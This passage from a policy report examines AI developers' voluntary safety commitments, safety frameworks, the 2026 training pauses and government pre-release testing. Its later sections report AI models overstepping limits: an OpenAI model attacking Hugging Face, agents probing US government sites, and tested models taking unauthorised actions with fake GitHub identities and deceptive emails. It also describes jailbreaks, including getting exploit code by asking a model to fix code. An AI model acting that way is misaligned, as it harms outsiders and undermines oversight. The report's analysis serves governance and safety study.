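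A company earned a point if its own public documents, released by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the phrase required. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They began with each company's technical reports, blog posts, system cards and policies, then used an AI search service to look for anything they had missed and read the pages it found. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they scored the company's flagship, which was o1 for OpenAI, Llama 3.3 for Meta and Phi-4 for Microsoft. Phi-4 is an awkward choice because it is a small model that the July scope clause may not have covered.

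Two of the researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest. The paper calls 76% substantial agreement, but two people guessing at yes-or-no questions would agree about half the time. Some of the disagreement came from how much detail companies published, and some from commitments that were hard to interpret, such as the one to "advance privacy".

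OpenAI's score shows what earned a point. It received 25 of the 30:

| Commitment | OpenAI's points | Why | Average of all 16 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | The o1 system card describes internal tests, and outside tests on all the listed subjects | 35% |
| Sharing information | 4 of 4 | OpenAI gives a US government institute early access to models and belongs to two safety groups | 53% |
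| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | It describes secure research environments and access controls, but no programme to detect insider threats | 23% |
| Rewarding outside reports | 2 of 2 | Its bug bounty programme covers flaws in models | 34% |
| Marking AI content | 4 of 4 | It watermarks content, built a detector for its images and works on a shared standard | 92% |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | It published test results, but no full account of o1's limitations and no list of appropriate uses | 64% |
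| Research on risks to society | 3 of 4 | It does safety research, but its documents mention no trust and safety team | 55% |
| Helping society | 2 of 3 | It works on cancer care and trains teachers, but has no broad programme to explain AI to citizens | 35% |

Some of these decisions could easily have gone the other way. OpenAI lost the point for limitations even though the o1 system card discussed several safety problems. Cohere earned the same point by listing the languages its model supports.

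### The results

The abstract reports an average of 52%, with OpenAI highest at 83%. Apple was lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Adding up the individual scores gives an average of about 53%. They put Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77%, Microsoft at 73%, and Amazon and Meta at 67%. (In the running text, Anthropic and Microsoft tie with OpenAI, but the paper's own tables do not support this.)

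The abstract also singles out the protection of model weights, with an average score of 17% and 11 companies at zero. The tables show 23% and ten companies at zero because they give Palantir all three points on the grounds that, as far as the researchers know, it does not train frontier models. Scoring Palantir at zero produces the abstract's figures. Leaving Palantir out seems fairer, and gives an average of 18% for the other 15 companies, with ten at zero. Whichever figures are used, most signers had published nothing showing how they protected their model weights.

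Eight companies also automatically received all four points for marking AI content because their flagship models do not produce images or sound. Half of Palantir's 14 points were automatic, and the researchers found no evidence that it did any red-teaming. Without the automatic points, the overall average falls to just under 50%.

The average score for red-teaming was 35%, and six companies earned no points. Seven companies showed that they red-teamed internally and eight that they used outside testers, but only five showed both: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI earned the point for covering every subject on the White House's list.

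Even some of the points for external red-teaming are based on weak evidence. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned theirs by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public contest held in 2023. The flagship models of Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI came out in 2024, so the contest cannot have tested them.

The companies that signed in July scored much higher, averaging 69%. The paper gives an average of 42.5% for the September group, although the companies' individual scores average between 44% and 45%. The gap was wider for red-teaming, where the July group earned 57% of the available points and the September group 21%.

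Signing early probably had little to do with a company's score. Six of the seven July signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers, and they have the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI, which signed in September. Forum membership earns two points for sharing information, but members would still score much higher than the rest without them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. That seems right, and it makes the 52% average a poor guide to how OpenAI or Google behaved, because the average mixes companies that train frontier models with companies that mostly sell other software.

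### Disclosure and compliance

A company earns a point in this study by publishing evidence that it did something. It may have done work without publishing enough to earn the point, or earned the point by describing work it did badly.

Salesforce's *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments* (2024) illustrates the first problem. It reports 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but Wang and colleagues gave Salesforce no points for red-teaming because the company had not said whether the internal exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, and had not described the external ones in enough detail. Salesforce may have tested its models thoroughly, but neither the researchers nor other readers could tell from its report.

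The scores can also give companies too much credit, which is harder to spot. Under yes-or-no scoring, a company earns the same point for a week of red-teaming as for six months, whether or not it fixed what the testers found. The researchers also gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other actions worked against those steps. Meta earned the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although the encryption on its platform prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

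Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scores lose information, that they may have missed documents, and that a company might keep a promise without publishing proof. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but for each of the three points on protecting model weights, at least one company published enough to earn it, so the others could probably have disclosed something too.

They also write that the companies promised to publish information only under the commitment on public reporting. But the red-teaming commitment also includes a promise to disclose red-teaming and safety procedures, so a company that tested a model within scope in private and published nothing about its procedures did break part of its promise.

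The public-reporting scores are therefore the best evidence of broken promises, because the companies had agreed to publish this information. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models. Only five reported safety evaluations for severe dangers such as biological weapons, and only five gave the results of the red-teaming they used to decide whether a model was fit for release. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only companies to do both. Google described three kinds of external testing for Gemini but not the results, and Meta's model card for Llama 3.3 also gave methods without findings. If the scope clause covered those models, Google and Meta broke their commitment to public reporting.

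The study is mixed evidence for Wiener's argument. OpenAI, Google and Meta, which opposed SB 1047, all showed that they did internal and external red-teaming, so it is less likely that they opposed the bill because they were skipping the tests altogether. But the study doesn't show how good the tests were, which SB 1047's auditors would have had the access to find out.

An earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review had a similar result. In 2024 she asked the seven original signers what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less evidence of information sharing and public reporting. Her findings, too, depended on what the companies chose to tell her.

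Wang and colleagues recommend that each future commitment state its goal and what evidence would show that a company had met it. They also recommend fitting commitments to what a company does, because a firm that trains no models has no weights of its own to guard. Companies should report publicly on their progress, perhaps six months after signing, and say whether the commitments changed what they did. White House officials conceded in 2023 that some of the companies were already doing some of what they promised, so even a score of 100% would not show that the commitments had caused the good behaviour.

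### After the Biden administration

The researchers praised one existing practice, a web page on which Anthropic matched its commitments with the actions it had taken. Anthropic keeps an archived copy from November 2024. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that the company had removed the White House commitments from its site by early March 2025, and credited a watchdog group, The Midas Project, with noticing. A separate Biden-era pledge on AI-generated sexual images stayed up. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, said the company still intended to honour its commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). In July 2026 Anthropic was again publishing a general account of how it meets its voluntary commitments.

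Anthropic's removal of a web page made its promise to test models harder for outsiders to check, though it did not break the promise. The company needed nobody's permission to remove the page.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office in January 2025. He could not revoke the commitments, because only the companies that had made them could withdraw them. But Biden's White House had said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", and the officials who might have done so were leaving office.

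Signing the commitments may even have become a political liability. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded records of 16 technology companies' dealings with the Biden administration, as part of an investigation into whether it had pressed AI companies to censor their products. The Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists the same 16 companies that signed the commitments. Jordan wanted communications about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination", according to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*. The companies had promised the Biden administration to work on both, so any that published a detailed report on how it had kept that promise risked giving the committee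 evidence.

The commitments were written to last until a law replaced them. Congress still has not passed one, so they remain in effect, although the White House obtained a new set of promises in its 2026 accord.

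## The companies' own safety frameworks, from the Seoul summit to the pauses of 2026

In May 2024, 16 companies promised to hold back dangerous models, which the White House commitments had not required. The governments of Britain and South Korea announced the promise on May 21 at an AI summit in Seoul. It led many developers to publish safety frameworks, a practice Anthropic had begun in September 2023.

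### What the companies promised in Seoul

The signers were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

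The framework had to set thresholds, the levels of risk the company would consider intolerable unless reduced. The company had to explain how it chose the thresholds, how it would keep its models below them, and what it would do if a model reached one. It promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard could bring the risk back down. The promise covered training as well as release. It applied to any model that matched the most advanced ones, whereas the July 2023 commitments had covered only models that surpassed them.

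The companies chose their own thresholds, which gave them a lot of discretion. But under the text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", so a company with a very vague threshold has not kept its promise. A company's approach may also "evolve" with the science as long as the company explains the change publicly, and companies have since relied on that kind of flexibility.

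### Who met the deadline

Ten of the 16 had published a framework by March 2025, a month after the deadline, according to METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, although xAI's was only a draft. Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing practices without addressing severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

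Four more companies joined the commitments after the summit. Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, while 01.AI and Minimax did not. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's survey of the frameworks, counted the same twelve companies in its December 2025 update as it had in March. None of the companies that missed the deadline had published a framework in the ten months since, and they had faced no consequences. Some may have felt that they had no frontier model to write about, but that explanation is less plausible for Mistral and Zhipu, which compete to build general-purpose models.

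Some companies published a framework but still did not fulfil the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded all 16 companies nine days after the deadline. It found that ten had not delivered everything they had promised, including Meta and xAI, which had published something. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Even the better frameworks had vague thresholds, which the Seoul text had tried to rule out.

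### What later graders found

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has graded developers' safety practices since 2024. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. Staff collected evidence up to June 3 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in six areas covering 37 indicators, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The published scores are averages of the experts' grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

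The table compares these results with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025). The last column gives the 2026 grade for safety frameworks alone.

| Company | Overall, July 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Safety framework, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) | C- |
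| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | F (0.62) | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | D (1.23) | F (0.65) | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | F (0.47) | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | F |

The institute is not neutral, since it gives companies credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Several of the experts are also well-known critics of the industry. The grades probably reflect a stricter standard than many regulators would apply, and a company with a C+ may do a lot of testing. The ranking is more trustworthy than the grades, because the Midas Project also put Anthropic first and the institute's top four companies all publish frameworks.

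The written findings are more useful than the grades for judging self-regulation. xAI had a framework, but the experts found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision. OpenAI's leadership could overrule its internal safety advisory group. The experts could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release without executives' agreement. They also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a danger threshold.

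Anthropic's overall score rose by 0.02 in the year it gave up its pledge. The score averages 37 indicators, so abandoning one promise can easily have little effect on it, even if that promise was the most important in the framework.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

A company can also test a model but delay publishing the results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, explaining that it considered the release experimental. It published a short card in mid-April and more detail later. Outside researchers complained that the first card contained too little about dangerous capabilities. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute,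 had checked the model.

The Seoul text partly supports both sides. It requires companies to assess a model's risks before deploying it and makes no exception for experimental releases, so Google had to finish its assessment by March 25. It also requires companies to be open about how they carry out their commitments, but sets no deadline for this. Google may well have kept to the letter of the commitments, but for three weeks people outside the company could not check, and even a full report in April would have come too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model in March.

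### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published on September 19, 2023, has the easiest history to follow of these frameworks because the company logs its changes. The original version defined a series of AI Safety Levels, which set the safeguards a model needed according to its ability. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's scaling outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures.

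Anthropic then revised the policy several times. The changes below come from the log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0.

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It stopped naming tests in advance, removed fixed rules on elicitation and safety margins, and allowed six months of model improvements between full assessments instead of three | Fixed methods went out of date, and frequent assessments left less time to improve the tests |
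| March 2025 | It dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, and added new capability thresholds | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| May 2025 | It no longer required its security to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model | Few employees could do it, and misuse by many users was the more likely danger |
| February 2026 | It dropped the promise to pause regardless of what competitors do | Less careful developers would carry on and set the pace |

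Each of the earlier changes had a sensible reason, but nearly all of them gave Anthropic more discretion. The company's security standard began to matter in May 2025, when Anthropic first treated a model as able to help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon. That same month, it relaxed part of the standard. Throughout, Anthropic kept its central promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

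That changed on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 separated what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the strict standards are now recommendations, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It describes this as a collective action problem because the danger to the world depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for.

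An Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance. Anthropic also told Business Insider that it had acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

Some promises to delay remain in an appendix on competitors. They apply to models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic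 says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a close race is the most likely case, and also the one where a promise to pause would set the company back most.

In exchange, Anthropic promised more disclosure. It publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must say publicly when it considers a model's risks high in absolute terms. If it justifies going ahead by citing the risks that other companies already create, its board and an independent trust must both approve. About once a year, a third party reviews whether Anthropic has followed its own procedures. Risk Reports themselves need outside review only when they cover a model above the two-years-in-one threshold and leave out a lot. These promises are easier to keep than a promise to pause. They are also easier to check, because anyone can notice a missing report, but only people who have seen the test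 results can tell that a pause should have happened and didn't.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. He asked why anyone else should make this commitment if Anthropic could not. In the *AI Safety Index*, experts called such changes a "moving goalpost" and urged Anthropic to reverse them.

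Anthropic can fairly defend its procedure, since it had always described the policy as a living document and it published the new version with its reasons. It could also cite the sentence in the Seoul commitments that lets approaches evolve. But reading that sentence as permission to drop the promise itself would be a stretch, because in the same text companies "commit" not to develop models whose risks they cannot control.

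The argument about careless competitors is sound but incomplete. A pause by one company adds little safety if it doesn't change what the others do. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is only useful when pausing is expensive. People who relied on Anthropic's promise learned in 2026 that it had always depended on market conditions. Anthropic's conclusion is close to Wiener's. Version 3.0 says the best way to implement its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

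### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a provision to its *Preparedness Framework* that allows it to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI has to confirm that this has happened, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering its safeguards, and judge that doing so does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards also have to stay stronger than the other developer's.

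OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's change in some ways. It applies only after a competitor has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic withdrew its promise in anticipation. It also requires OpenAI to remain safer than the competitor, but that means the least careful company sets the minimum. If a rival releases a model with almost no protection, OpenAI could weaken its own safeguards a great deal and still be the safer of the two. If the rival then applied a similar clause to OpenAI's weaker safeguards, each could justify its next step by pointing at the other. The condition about overall risk is supposed to stop that, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

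Since May 2026 OpenAI has had a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models that the law regulates. The company keeps the older framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The clause about rivals is in the older framework, so OpenAI remains free to rewrite it.

### Why a company might skip tests that it believes in

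A simple game with invented numbers illustrates the pressure that both companies describe. Two developers each decide whether to test a new model properly or skip the tests and release it sooner. In each cell, the first number is developer A's payoff and the second is developer B's.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 6, 6 | 3, 8 |
| **A skips** | 8, 3 | 4, 4 |

If B tests, A gets 6 by testing and 8 by skipping. If B skips, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping. A does better by skipping in both cases, and so does B, so both skip and get 4 each. They would have got 6 each if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither is reckless or dishonest.

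Now suppose developers face a penalty for skipping tests. When B tests, A gains 2 points by skipping, so A will test only if the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is more than 2. If auditors catch only one in four skipped tests, the penalty must be more than 8, which is everything a developer could earn by skipping. If they catch three in four, a penalty of 2.7 is enough. A legislature can therefore get the same result with much smaller fines if it also pays for better inspection.

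An expected penalty between 1 and 2 is enough to make A test when B skips, because A then gains only 1 by skipping, but it is not enough when B tests. One developer would therefore test while the other profited from skipping, and the one that tested might reasonably complain that the rule put it at a disadvantage for being careful.

Two developers can sometimes do without a penalty if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each tests as long as the other does, and skips forever once the other has skipped. A developer that skips gains 2 points once, then gets 4 points instead of 6 in every later round. Testing is then worthwhile for a developer that values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Anthropic's promise to match competitors with strong safety measures works a bit like this. But each developer must know whether the other has really tested, and companies guard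 that information.

The numbers also don't measure the effect of reputation. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that reputation is a powerful force. When recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail" those companies become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do so. He has sometimes seen similar effects with customers and the media, and calls the result a "race to the top", though he accepts that competition can also drive a race to the bottom.

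In the model, a company that would lose more than 2 points' worth of staff and customers by skipping tests will test even without a law. But it loses them only if they find out, so with a one-in-four chance of discovery, the loss again has to exceed 8 points. Reputation should therefore work best on what everyone can see, and the history of the frameworks fits this fairly well. Published frameworks spread from Anthropic to eleven other companies in about 18 months, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* credits them with laying the foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The frameworks' costly promise to stop when a model became too dangerous did not last as well.

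The model makes companies look worse than they are in at least one respect. Their payoffs leave out the harm that an untested AI model could do to the company itself, through lawsuits, an attack on its own systems, or the effects on its employees, who would have to live with the results. Some of these harms became much less hypothetical in 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

In the summer, after an OpenAI model attacked the AI startup Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also attributes the pause to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack.

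The company announced new monitoring along with the pause. Fortune (2026) reported that automated tools would alert the company's safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the teams could not show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they would have to stop the training run or test. This rule is more useful than a general promise to pause because it sets a time limit and makes stopping the default when people are unsure.

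OpenAI also said it was rewriting its framework, much of which dated from 2023. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. The article noted that neither company was actually stopping.

OpenAI paused again in September, after more trouble with its agents. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again. Condon placed the decision a few hours after a disclosure on Friday, September 25, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, dated the pause from September 20 to October 1. The difference is small, but the public has only the company's word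 for when training stopped and restarted.

Anthropic followed on November 30, when Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted "a higher standard of alignment and security" than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

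These pauses count against the simple model and against the most cynical reading of self-regulation. In July the *AI Safety Index* had noted that every company's support for a pause depended on others stopping at the same time, and that none had offered to go first. Within five months OpenAI and Anthropic had each stopped important work, though no law or agreement required it. Anthropic did so nine months after dropping its written promise to pause, so the text of its framework was a poor guide to its behaviour, for better as well as for worse.

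Amodei called a delay of six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are so close together. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right, because six weeks is a real sacrifice for one company, but its competitors keep training in the meantime, and Anthropic itself is continuing with smaller-scale research. This is the collective action problem from version 3.0. A company can act in good faith and make a sacrifice, yet still provide very little of the safety that the public wants.

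The delay came after considerable criticism. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the signers accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop the unilateral pause. By November 24 they had counted more than 1,000 signatures, from safety researchers as well as people who want AI to develop faster.

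Amodei answers that a careful company at the front can raise the others' standards, and that Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The criticism seems fair. The promise to stop is also hard to test from outside, since it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe.

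In the same essay, Amodei also outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and evaluators working inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. A law would also spare developers the antitrust risk of arranging a slowdown among themselves, over which chatbot subscribers have already sued.

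## Government testing before release, by agreement

In each of those pauses, a company judged its own models. A developer can also let a government test a model before release. Government testers have no product to sell, which removes part of the conflict of interest, but under the arrangements made since 2023 they depend on the developer for access.

### The British and American agreements

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced there that leading developers had agreed to let governments test new models before release. The agreement took the form of a statement by the summit's chair and had no legal force. The same year, Britain set up the body now called the AI Security Institute, which tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities and possible misuse.

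Within six months there was a dispute over whether the companies were keeping their promise. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the institute test a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close. Anthropic's Jack Clark replied that such testing was a good idea but very hard to carry out. Access later improved, and by 2026 the institute typically tested models before public release, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The companies seem to have been slow to keep the promise rather than determined to break it, but for the first few months the institute could do little except ask them for access.

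In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the institute's American counterpart in the Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The government would "receive access to major new models" before and after their release, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The research service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

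Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements on May 5, 2026. Developers may supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Government testers can therefore use versions like the "helpful-only" model from Anthropic's own weapons tests. CAISI also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Meta was not among the five companies.

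A testing body that is independent of the companies can still depend on the current administration. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that CAISI had just appointed Chris Fall as director. His predecessor, a former Anthropic employee, had reportedly lost the job after four days.

### What a government tester adds

Some government testers are very good. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Bloomberg describes the British institute as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. In July 2026 its researchers tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cybersecurity classifiers turned off. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models took 19 unauthorised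 actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

The institute reported all this itself. A more cautious test might have missed the behaviour, but this one exposed outsiders to it. Government testers can make the same kinds of mistakes as company testers. The institute is now building network controls and live monitoring.

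Governments also know things that companies don't. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American electronic spying and code-breaking, knows of unpublished software flaws and methods of attack, so it can tell whether a flaw that a model finds is really new. A government scientist with access to the records of old weapons programmes might be able to tell whether a model's plan for a pathogen would work, which Anthropic's reviewers could judge only indirectly. A body that tests several companies' models can also put the same questions to all of them.

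Government testers have sometimes published results that a company might have preferred to keep private. In November 2024 the American and British institutes released a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases, using publicly known bypass techniques called *jailbreaks*.

Such reports may have become rarer in the United States. On June 30, 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible, and pointed out that CAISI had warned businesses in its published work about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

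### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order meant to turn these separate agreements into a common procedure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for developers.

The director of the NSA uses the tests to decide, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models". The decision depends only on "advanced cyber capabilities", so the order would not cover a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but poor at hacking. The order gives CAISI no role, although the director consults its parent agency.

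Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The 30 days come before this limited release, which is earlier than the public release that many news reports described. Because 30 days is the maximum, a developer that gave access for two days would still be within the order's terms.

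The order rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It doesn't say what happens if testers find a serious danger, and it gives them no power to delay a release. The Congressional Research Service lists other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

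An earlier draft would have allowed 90 days. Trump had planned to sign that version in late May but held back after objections from industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former AI adviser, according to an adviser cited by PPC Land (2026). Industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

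People in the industry had reason to object to the longer period, because a model can lose much of its lead over competitors in 90 days. But the draft was voluntary too, so a company could have ignored it. They fought it anyway, which suggests they expected developers to feel obliged to comply.

### The testing and recall of Claude Fable 5

A week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Both governments had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, and the American government then forced Fable 5 off the market. The table is based on Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

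| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks before June 9 | The US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's staff tried to bypass Fable 5's safeguards | Anthropic, which invited the outsiders |
| June 9 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out | Anthropic |
| June 12 | The government barred foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shut them off for everyone | The Commerce Department |
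| June 26 | Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back | The Commerce Department |
| June 30 | The restrictions on both models ended | The Commerce Department |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returned with a new classifier | Anthropic |

The testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic did not say in either announcement how many of those hours the governments spent or how long they had the model. Nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic released the model expecting people to find narrower jailbreaks.

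The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic, the technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

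Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the finding, but the comparison with other models is the right test, and other researchers with the Amazon report could repeat that comparison. Anthropic also trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless programming requests.

CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. The public learned the government's verdict from the company whose safeguards were tested. Anthropic published the result on the same day that Budd wrote his letter about CAISI's reports.

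The dispute was partly about what counts as failing a test. The testers had been looking for a universal jailbreak, and the government acted on a narrow one. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score higher on ease because the request was so simple. Such a scale would have been more useful before the recall, though a public body should probably have the final say on the scores.

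### The export controls behind the recall

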